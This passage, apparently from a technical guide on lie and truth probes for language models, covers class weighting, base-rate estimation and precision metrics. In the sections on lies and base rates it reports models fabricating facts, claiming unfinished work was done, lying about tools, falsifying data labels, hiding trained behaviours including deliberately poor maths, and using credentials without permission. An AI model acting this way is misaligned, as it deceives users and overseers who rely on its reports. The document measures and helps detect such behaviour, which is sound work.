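Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with 17 different class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weighting affected the classifiers early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same class weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weighting made no more difference than changing the starting point. The effect also faded in a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases, although the most extreme weightings took more than 100 passes to settle, far more than the usual three or four.

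An L2 penalty restored some of the effect because it stops the model's weights from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton consider this remedy odd, since the strength of the penalty then determines how much the class weights matter. Later work supports the distinction between separable and overlapping classes. According to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), class weights affect only the speed of convergence on separable data, but help determine the intercept on overlapping data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that class weights corrected for imbalance in simple models on overlapping synthetic data, but had no effect in deep networks trained on imbalanced image data, even with an L2 penalty.

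Removing examples differs from reweighting them because it can remove those nearest the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton discarded images of one class, their networks assigned more test images to the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. *Handling Inter-class and Intra-class Imbalance in Class-imbalanced Learning* (2021) illustrates the cause with 3 points from one class and 15 from another. The widest-margin boundary lies too close to the smaller class, which has fewer points near the edge. If both classes are normally distributed, the most extreme of 15 points lies on average 1.74 standard deviations from its class mean and the most extreme of 3 lies 0.85 from its own, so the boundary moves about 0.45 standard deviations towards the smaller class. The log term in the linear discriminant moves the boundary in the same direction, but here the size of the shift depends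 on a few extreme points.

Most truth probes use a penalty, so class weights usually have some effect on them. The size of the effect depends on the penalty, which the builder probably chose for other reasons. A builder who wants a particular threshold is better off setting it directly.

### Ten positives or fewer

Tyagi and Heimersheim provide the most direct evidence about how the training mix affects probes of this kind. Their uneven training sets had 1 to 10 positives and either 1,750 negatives (for spam) or 340 (for dishonest answers). They compared these with balanced sets that had the same number of positives.

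The spam probes read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B as it processed Enron emails. The honesty probes read layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to answer otherwise. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. They repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data. They tested four families of probe: linear probes, linear probes on features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts), probes that compare an activation with the two class averages, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

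The table shows the average change from using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
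| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, probes trained on Enron | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, probes trained on Enron | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With few positives, the extra negatives improved the ranking by about as much as in the 100-direction calculation above. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC barely improved, although recall on MASK still rose by 0.041. On text-message spam, which was absent from the training data, the results were mixed for the smallest sets and worse for the larger ones. The extra negatives were all emails, so they may have taught the probes more about ordinary email than about spam in general.

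These results don't show that an uneven mix is better in itself, because for three of the probe families the experiment kept the effective mix even and varied how much the probes could learn about the negatives. The linear and autoencoder probes used a loss that gave both classes the same total weight, so with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted as much as 175 negatives. The probes that compare class averages depend on the mix only through the accuracy of those averages. The paper lists no class weights for the attention probes, which had lower AUROCs when negatives were abundant but often reached high recall on balanced training data.

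The experiment also measures only ranking. Neither AUROC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends on the intercept, so the study does not show whether the probes' default thresholds or probabilities would be useful in a stream where positives are rare.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write extra spam emails based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives with these emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell when the positives were increased to ten or twenty times the original number, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have started learning the language model's style.

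### Choosing a mix

Builders who collect far more true statements than false ones, or the reverse, can train on the data as they are or balance the classes by discarding examples of the larger class (downsampling), repeating or creating examples of the smaller one (upsampling), or applying class weights. The most careful comparison of resampling methods comes from clinical prediction, where van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. Of the 2,695 tumours in their training data, 518 (19%) were malignant. They trained on the unchanged data and on versions corrected by downsampling, by repeating malignant cases, and by SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones.

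All the models had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.80, but the corrected ones greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Their log odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, and the formula for sampling by label gives 1.44. By the study's measure of harms and benefits, treating every patient with a risk above 30% from a corrected model would have been worse than treating nobody.

The corrections seemed useful only at the default threshold of 50%, where the uncorrected logistic regression detected 31% of malignant tumours and the corrected models detected 69% to 75%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19% had much the same effect. At the default threshold, logistic regression misses most of the rare cases because few of them have a predicted probability above 50%. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* repeats a common but mistaken explanation, that logistic regression minimises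 overall classification error and so favours the larger class. Logistic regression maximises the probability of the labels, not the number of correct classifications.

In the simulations, downsampling worsened ranking the most, especially with few events and many predictors. In one setting, it left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without, with 24 predictors for each patient. Unpenalized logistic regression then often separated the classes perfectly and failed to converge. Truth probes have far more dimensions than these models, so they are probably at least as sensitive to lost data.

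Results vary more for other kinds of model. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites work in which resampling appeared to improve ranking for some machine-learning methods but often led them to predict too many events. For a linear probe, the choice depends mainly on how many examples of the rarer class the builder has and whether anyone will use the probabilities.

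| Training data | When to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | a random labelled sample of the stream, with at least a few hundred statements in the rarer class | default threshold flags few rare cases |
| Class weights | few examples of one class and many of the other, when ranking is the aim | probabilities too high for the rarer class; weak effect on separable data |
| Downsampling | more examples of the common class than the builder can afford to process | noisier weights, and the same error in probabilities |
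| Repeated examples | software that does not accept class weights | no new information, and the same error in probabilities |
| New artificial examples | a handful of real examples, and time to check the new ones for variety | probe may learn the style of the generator |

Repeating every false statement ten times has the same effect on the loss as giving false statements a weight of ten. Anyone who does this should split the data into training and test sets first, or copies of the same statement will end up in both.

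Artificial examples are less of a compromise for factual statements than for spam or lies, because swapping values in a table produces as many false sentences as a builder needs, each with a known label. Observed lies from a particular model can't be produced this way, so when a builder needs them, it is better to start by keeping every negative example and weighting the classes.

With any of these methods, the builder should record how many statements of each class were in the original stream and how many went into training. These counts give the fractions s_F and s_T, which are needed to calculate how far the intercept has moved.

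## Estimating how often statements are false in use

The text a probe will run on may contain a very different share of false statements than the probe's training data, so estimating that share requires measuring it in that text. The first step is to decide what to count, because the same text has different base rates per token, per claim, per answer and per conversation.

### Tokens, claims, answers and conversations

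Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false, that each answer contains 20 claims and that errors are independent. The chance that an answer contains no false claim is then 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, so 33% of answers contain at least one. The other rows of the table assume that a conversation has five answers, that a claim is 15 tokens long and that a false claim goes wrong at a single token, such as a year.

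| Unit | Calculation | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.02 / 15 | 0.13% |
| Claim | assumed | 2% |
| Answer | 1 − 0.98²⁰ | 33% |
| Conversation | 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ | 87% |

Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get several facts wrong in one answer. If each answer contains 20 claims and 2% of all claims are false, the share of answers containing an error could be as low as 2%, if the false claims fill whole answers, or as high as 40%, if no answer has more than one false claim.

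OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per response for real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. A gpt-5-thinking response had 7.2 correct claims on average, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained some mistake. The true share may be lower because errors cluster, but the 4.8% figure leaves out minor errors, so we can't use it to determine how much they cluster.

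The right unit for the estimate is the one the probe scores. A probe that reads the last token of each sentence gives one score per sentence, so its user needs the share of sentences that are false. If the user instead flags an answer whenever any of its sentences scores above the threshold, they have to measure the probe's error rates again on whole answers. At the running example's false-positive rate of 15.9% per sentence, this rule would flag 97% of answers made up of 20 true sentences, assuming independent scores.

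### False statements and lies

A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken, so Hopkins and colleagues counted a response as a lie only if the model knew it was false. As in the MASK benchmark, they compared the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, and this review changed about 25% of the labels. Many times when a model seemed to agree with a user against its own belief, the cause was probably random variation in its answers.

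The overall lie rates of 20% to 42% across four open models come from settings designed to elicit lies. In one, a chess-playing model was told in its instructions that it would face permanent shutdown if its rating passed 1,200. The rates depend heavily on these settings, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same models lie in ordinary use.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When grading dishonesty, it could also read the model's private reasoning, so a "fabricated fact" is a claim the model presented as true although its reasoning indicated that it was not. The table gives rates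 for the four most common kinds of dishonesty, with GPT-5.2 for comparison.

| Flagged responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished work that was not done | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools or their results | 65 | 207 |

The four categories together make up at most about 1% of GPT-5.4's responses, and less if some responses fall into more than one. Three of the four concern the model's own work or confidence rather than facts about the world, so a probe trained on sentences about cities and chemical elements may not detect them.

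Figures for GPT-5.2 allow a rough comparison between the rates of lies and errors. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reports a major error in 5.8% of responses to prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. Fabricated facts appeared in 0.27% of responses, less than a twentieth of that rate. The comparison could be off in either direction, because the grader can miss a lie that the model's reasoning does not reveal and also raises false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes the grader for fabricated facts as having lower precision.

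### Ordinary use and hard questions

Benchmarks usually give much higher error rates than ordinary use, because their builders look for questions that models get wrong. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. The models got 2.5% wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, which asks about things that people commonly get wrong. The ARC figure is surprisingly low for models of this size and rests on 5 wrong answers out of 200, but the difference between the two rates is far too large to be chance. The same models took both benchmarks, so the difference came from the questions.

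A benchmark made of real questions can also give an unrealistic error rate. The third benchmark, Natural Questions, consists of queries that people typed into Google, and the four models got 74% of them wrong. A person using a stronger model with web search would see far fewer errors on the same questions.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Error rates ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA to 76% for Dream 7B on HotpotQA. They counted a question as wrong only if all three of a model's sampled answers were wrong, so the error rate for individual answers was at least this high.

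AI companies also test their newest models on hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that error rates on these are much higher than in production. Its tests of dishonesty in coding use tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. The test closest to ordinary use replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them and milder misbehaviour in 13.62%. Neither figure measures how often the model lies, because the flags cover both dishonest reports and other misconduct, such as using credentials without permission.

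| Material | Models | Rate | Kind of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT traffic with browsing | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% of claims false | ordinary use |
| Prompts modelled on ChatGPT use | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% of claims false | close to ordinary use |
| ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5.4 | 0.32% of responses with a fabricated fact | ordinary use |
| ARC-Challenge | four small models | 2.5% of answers false | exam questions |
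| Natural Questions | four small models | 74% of answers false | real searches, no web access |
| TruthfulQA | four small models | 93% of answers false | chosen to mislead |
| Three sets of factual questions | four models of 7–8 billion parameters | 29% to 76% of questions | hard questions |
| Settings of Hopkins and colleagues | four open models | 20% to 42% of responses are lies | built to elicit lies |

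Published error rates for the same model can also disagree. For GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's earlier chart gives an error rate of 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses, while Aigazine reports 1.1% and 7.3% from the later system card. The claim rate is lower in the later test but the response rate is higher, so the two tests must differ in their prompts, their graders or the way they split responses into claims. A builder can use such figures to guess whether the base rate is nearer 1% or 50%, but not to tell 2% from 5%.

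### Labelling a random sample

The direct way to estimate a base rate is to draw statements at random from the stream, check each one and take the share that are false. If k of n statements are false, the estimate is p = k/n and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a poor 95% interval when k is small, and can even produce a negative lower limit. Wilson's interval avoids this:

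[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a stream in which 2% of the sampled statements turn out to be false, it gives the following limits.

| Statements labelled | False | 95% interval for the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.6% to 2.6% |

Estimating how often responses contain lies requires far larger samples. If 0.3% of responses contain a lie, a builder has to label about 20,000 responses to get an interval of plus or minus a quarter of the estimate.

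If a sample of n statements contains no false ones, the 95% upper limit on the base rate of false statements is about 3/n. After 300 statements, all true, the base rate could still be 1%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

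These intervals assume independent statements, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. This reduces the information in the sample by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims taken from each answer and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 500 claims from 25 answers give about as much information as 172 independent claims. Taking a few claims from each of many answers is better.

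The sample also has to be drawn from all the statements the model makes in use. Sampling only statements that users complained about, or that the probe flagged, would overestimate how often statements are false. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

A builder without access to the stream can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had newer models regenerate the final response in each. In the related study by Williams and colleagues, misbehaviour rates estimated this way differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent private traffic. Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for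 behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, which its short conversations seldom include.

Checkers make mistakes too, and at low base rates their false alarms matter most. If they wrongly reject 1% of true statements, a stream with 2% false statements will appear to have almost 3%. The rates for GPT-5.4 have the same problem because they count responses that a grader flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses, those errors would account for nearly all of the 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 responses.

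### Correcting the share of flags

If someone knows a detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests, and researchers now use it for language models that grade other models' answers. It applies equally to a truth probe. The flags consist of correct flags on false statements and mistaken flags on true ones:

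share flagged = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The probe in the running example has a true-positive rate of 84.1% and a false-positive rate of 15.9%. If it flags 20% of a stream, the estimated base rate is (20 − 15.9)/(84.1 − 15.9), or 6%. Most of the flags are mistakes, and the estimate depends on the 4.1 points left after subtracting the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate in the stream is 14% instead, 6 points are left and the estimate becomes 8.6%.

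An error of one point in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about (1 − base rate)/(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) points in the opposite direction. An error of one point in the true-positive rate moves it by base rate/(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) points. At a base rate of 2%, these are 1.44 and 0.03 points, so an error in the false-positive rate moves the estimate 49 times as far. At a base rate of 90%, an error in the true-positive rate moves it nine times as far as an equal error in the false-positive rate.

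Suppose a builder measured the running example's error rates on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, then counted flags on 10,000 statements from a stream with a base rate of 2%. The false-positive rate has a standard error of 1.16 points, which contributes 1.7 points to the standard error of the estimate. Sampling error in the number of flags contributes 0.6 points, and error in the true-positive rate contributes almost nothing. The 95% interval is about 2% ± 3.4 points, which includes zero. Checking 64 random statements from the stream would give the same standard error.

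A builder can narrow the interval by measuring the false-positive rate on more true statements, or by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 2, the false-positive rate is 2.3% and the interval narrows to ± 2.0 points, even though the probe then misses half of the false statements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing labelling between the two classes to make the interval as narrow as possible.

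A weak probe makes the correction much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, Youden's J, is small. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.68 in the running example but 0.04 for the probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. With that probe, an error of one point in the false-positive rate would move the estimated base rate by about 25 points. If the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the true-positive rate is higher.

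When a detector flags a smaller share of cases than its false-positive rate, the estimated base rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, sets such estimates to zero. The model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%, so false positives alone could explain any flagged share below 9%. An estimate of zero therefore means only that the data can't distinguish the base rate from zero.

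The same study calculates an interval that covers all the main sources of chance error. It drew papers at random with replacement, counted the flags among their pairs, drew new true-positive and false-positive rates from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a truth probe, a builder would draw whole conversations instead of papers, so that the interval reflects how errors cluster within conversations.

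No correction can recover a base rate from zero flags when the detector misses most failures. This happened in one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. In other batches, the correction multiplied the flagged rate by three to six, but the paper presents this only as an order of magnitude. The correction requires error rates and flags in the same unit, but the recall used, about 20%, was the share of failure types that the checker caught, while the flags counted single turns.

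The probe's true-positive and false-positive rates also have to be measured on statements similar to those in use. A probe tested on sentences with swapped values may have a different false-positive rate on a model's own prose. Its true-positive rate can also change when a new model makes different mistakes. Darshan and colleagues found that between 16% and 77% of a model's errors, depending on the model and the questions, were wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Detectors that look for disagreement between answers were close to chance on these errors and did well on the rest. These detectors are not truth probes, but a probe could also miss certain kinds of errors, and those kinds could vary between models.

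Builders who can label some of the stream can avoid this assumption and still make use of the flags. The method PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, starts from the share of false statements in the labelled sample and adds an adjustment:

base rate = share false in sample + λ × (share flagged in stream − share flagged in sample)

If the sample contains a smaller share of flagged statements than the stream, it probably contains too few false statements as well, so the estimate rises. The builder chooses λ to minimize the variance. With a very large stream, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between flags and labels. In the running example, that reduction is 47% when half the statements are false, but only 6% at a base rate of 2%, where 500 labels give the same precision as about 534 would without the probe.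 The probe therefore saves little labelling when false statements are rare. Its scores contain more information than its flags, and some methods for correcting a probe's probabilities use the full distribution of scores to estimate the base rate.

### When to estimate again

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat the measurement. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Rates can also fall. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, ran tests for OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000 runs.

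Williams and colleagues estimate the rate of false statements for a model not yet in use by having it write new responses to conversations that users had with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 responses, much closer to the eventual 207 than GPT-5.2's rate of 65 was. The method was less accurate for fabricated facts, predicting 127 cases when the actual rate was 322, and GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was closer. Such a forecast can provide a provisional base rate until labels from real use are available.

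New users and new topics can change the base rate even if the model stays the same. If 2% of statements on familiar topics and 30% on obscure ones are false, and a tenth of all statements are on obscure topics, the base rate is 4.8%. If new users double the share of statements on obscure topics, the base rate rises to 7.6%, even though the model is just as accurate on each kind of topic as before. Estimating the rate separately for each topic or user group lets a builder recalculate the overall rate when the proportions change.

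Rates also drift without any obvious event. Williams and colleagues found that typical week-to-week variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect updates to the models' instructions.

Labeling a small random sample regularly can catch large changes in the base rate. Suppose a builder expects a base rate of 2% and labels 100 random statements each week. Six or more will be false in only about 1.5% of weeks if the rate is still 2%, but in 94% of weeks if it has risen to 10%. The builder can also track the share of statements that the probe flags, which takes no extra labeling and can give an earlier warning. But that share could rise because more statements are false or because the false-positive rate has gone up, and the builder needs fresh labels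 to tell which.

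## What a score on a balanced test means at other base rates

A builder can use a probe's true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and an estimate of the base rate to calculate how often the probe's flags will be right in use. The calculation assumes that the true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in use as in the test. Even if they are, a probe whose flags are right 84% of the time on a balanced test can be right only 10% of the time where false statements are rare.

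### From error rates to precision

In a stream of N statements, the probe correctly flags N × base rate × true-positive rate of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) / [base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

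This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. The same reasoning gives the negative predictive value:

negative predictive value = [(1 − base rate) × true-negative rate] / [(1 − base rate) × true-negative rate + base rate × (1 − true-positive rate)]

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 statements and the probe in the running example, with its threshold still at 1.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Negative predictive value |
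|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 168 | 1,555 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 841 | 1,428 | 37% | 98% |
| 50% | 4,207 | 793 | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | 7,572 | 159 | 98% | 37% |

If the base rate of false statements is 2%, there are 49 true statements for every false one. The probe flags a much smaller share of the true statements than of the false ones, but there are so many true statements that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by about nine to one.

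When 90% of statements are false, the probe's flags are reliable, but only 841 of the 2,269 statements it leaves unflagged (37%) are true. Someone who used this probe to pick out true answers to trick questions would mostly pick false ones.

The formula is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a statement is false by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 5.3 for this probe. At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 5.3:49, or about 1:9. A flag multiplies the odds by the same factor at every base rate, so whether it is probably right depends on the starting odds. For this probe, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above 15.9%.

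At low base rates, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. If the probe caught every false statement and still flagged 15.9% of true ones, its precision at a base rate of 2% would rise only from 9.8% to 11.4%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 17.8%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but the probe then misses more false statements.

Uncertainty about the base rate makes precision uncertain too. The earlier sample of 500 labelled statements gave an interval of 1.1% to 3.6% for the base rate, so the probe's precision could be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

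A precision of 10% can still be useful. If 2% of statements are false, a reviewer has to read about 50 randomly chosen statements to find a false one, but only about 10 flagged statements. By reading the 1,723 flagged statements in the table, the reviewer would find 168 of the 200 false ones. The same precision would be unacceptable if software deleted every flagged statement.

### A test with 10% false statements

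Rateike, Cintas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Azaria and Mitchell's data in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023). They trained a classifier with the same design as Azaria and Mitchell's on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts. They then tested it on 800 statements about cities, of which 80 (10%) were false. They chose this share because they expected false statements to be rare in practice. They averaged the results over ten random draws of the test set.

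The classifier read activations from either BERT or Meta's OPT-6.7B. With activations from layer 20 of OPT, its recall was 0.74 and its precision was 0.33, so about two out of three flags were wrong.

The false-positive rate can be calculated from the published figures. The classifier flagged 22.5% of the 800 statements, or 180. Its recall was 0.742, so it caught about 59 of the 80 false statements. The other 121 statements it flagged were among the 720 true ones, a false-positive rate of about 17%. The balanced accuracy is (74% + 83%)/2, or about 79%. The last column of the table shows what the precision would have been at the same error rates if half the statements had been false.

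| Activations | Recall | Precision at 10% false | False-positive rate (derived) | Balanced accuracy (derived) | Precision at 50% false (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, layer 20 | 74% | 33% | 17% | 79% | 82% |
| OPT, layer 24 | 75% | 27% | 22% | 77% | 77% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 73% | 10% | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 43% | 13% | 32% | 55% | 57% |

On a balanced test of the same city statements, the OPT layer 20 classifier would have had much higher precision, with more than four out of five flags correct. Its error rates are close to those of the running example, so its precision at a base rate of 2% would be about 8%.

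The results for layer 10 of BERT show why recall should not be reported alone. Recall was 0.73, almost as high as for OPT, but only because the classifier flagged 74% of all the sentences. Its precision was 0.099, which matched the base rate of 10%, so it did no better than flagging 74% of the sentences at random.

These numbers are only a rough guide to how the OPT classifier would do elsewhere. Each test set had just 80 false statements, and recall on layer 20 varied between draws with a standard deviation of 4 points. The false statements were also made by swapping values in a table, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

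Rateike and colleagues write that the amount of false data in the test set doesn't affect a classifier's performance, because a classifier judges each sentence separately. That is true of recall and the false-positive rate, but not of precision.

Their own method compares a whole batch of sentences with a reference set of true sentences, rather than judging each one separately. It searches for a group of sentences whose activations are unusual in the same way. In one version of this method, applied to layer 24 of OPT, precision rose from 0.15 to 0.78 when the share of false statements rose from 10% to 50%. With fixed error rates, precision would have reached only about 0.6. The pattern was easier to find when more sentences shared it, and the implied false-positive rate fell from about 45% to 22%. When a detector's error rates change with the mix like this, the precision formula can't convert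 its results from one mix to another.

### What each measure hides

The next table gives the usual measures for the running example at four base rates, with the threshold at 1. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves.

| Measure | Question it answers | 2% false | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts are right? | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
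| Balanced accuracy | How well does the probe do on each class, on average? | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| AUROC | How often does a false statement score higher than a true one? | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F1 | How closely do the flagged statements match the false ones? | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| AUPRC | How high is precision, averaged over all levels of recall? | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
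| Precision | How likely is a flagged statement to be false? | 10% | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| Negative predictive value | How likely is an unflagged statement to be true? | 99.6% | 98% | 84% | 37% |

Accuracy doesn't show whether a probe is better than no probe. When 2% of statements are false, always answering "true" is 98% accurate, while the probe is 84% accurate. The OPT classifier was about 82% accurate on the city statements, where always answering "true" would have been 90% accurate. Yet both probes find most of the false statements, while always answering "true" finds none.

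Accuracy is constant in the table only because the probe does equally well on true and false statements at this threshold. With the threshold at 2, accuracy would be 97% at a base rate of 2% and 55% at a base rate of 90%.

**Balanced accuracy** doesn't reward a probe for always giving the same answer, but it doesn't show how errors are split between the two classes. The three hypothetical probes below all have a balanced accuracy of 84.1%.

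| Probe | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% false | Negative predictive value at 90% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags little | 69.2% | 1.0% | 59% | 26% |
| Running example | 84.1% | 15.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Flags a lot | 99.0% | 30.8% | 6% | 88% |

The probe that flags few statements is far better than the other two for finding rare false statements, while the probe that flags many is far better for finding rare true ones. If a paper reports only balanced accuracy, readers can't tell which probe to choose.

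Probes with very different balanced accuracies can also have nearly the same precision. A probe that flags 5% of false statements and 1% of true ones has a balanced accuracy of only 52%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is 9%, about the same as in the running example, but it flags far fewer of the false statements.

AUROC covers every threshold, but it doesn't show how many true statements rank above the false ones. An AUROC of 0.92 means that a false statement scores lower than about 8% of the true ones, on average. In a stream of 10,000 statements with 200 false ones, a false statement would rank below about 780 true ones on average. A reviewer working down from the highest score would soon see more true statements than false ones.

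**F1** takes no account of true statements that the probe correctly leaves unflagged, though it may seem more realistic because it changes with the base rate. When 90% of statements are false, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.95, higher than the probe's 0.91, so a detector that does nothing useful can score above 0.9. When 2% are false, flagging everything gives 0.04, so the probe's 0.17 is low but still much better than that baseline.

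**AUPRC** has a similar problem, since a random ranking scores about the base rate, which is 0.02 when 2% of statements are false and 0.9 when 90% are. An AUPRC of 0.9 might therefore come from an excellent ranking or a random one, depending on the test set. In the running example, AUPRC on a balanced set is 0.92, the same as AUROC to two decimals. Replacing AUROC with AUPRC does not make a balanced test more realistic.

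### The case for balanced accuracy and AUROC

The share of false statements in a test set usually reflects how the set was built rather than where people will use the probe. If one laboratory tests the running example on a set with 50% false statements and another uses a set with 10%, the first will report an F1 score of 0.84 and the second 0.51 for the same probe. Their balanced accuracies and AUROCs will agree apart from sampling error. Comparing probes across papers requires measures like these, which don't depend on the share of false statements.

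The proportion of lies can vary between test sets even within a single study. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a behaviour, then asked them about it and added control questions that the models should answer honestly. The set about a user's gender has 78 questions on the hidden behaviour and 80 controls, and the set about deliberately poor mathematics has 50 of each. A third set has 40 questions on each of four behaviours and 30 extra controls. If the questions about the other three behaviours also serve as controls, a model with one of these behaviours should lie on only 40 of the 190 questions. A probe that labels every answer honest would then be about 79% accurate on this set and about 50% accurate on the other two, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% on all three.

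Many researchers hold that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC when positives are rare, because AUROC can be high while most flags are wrong. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

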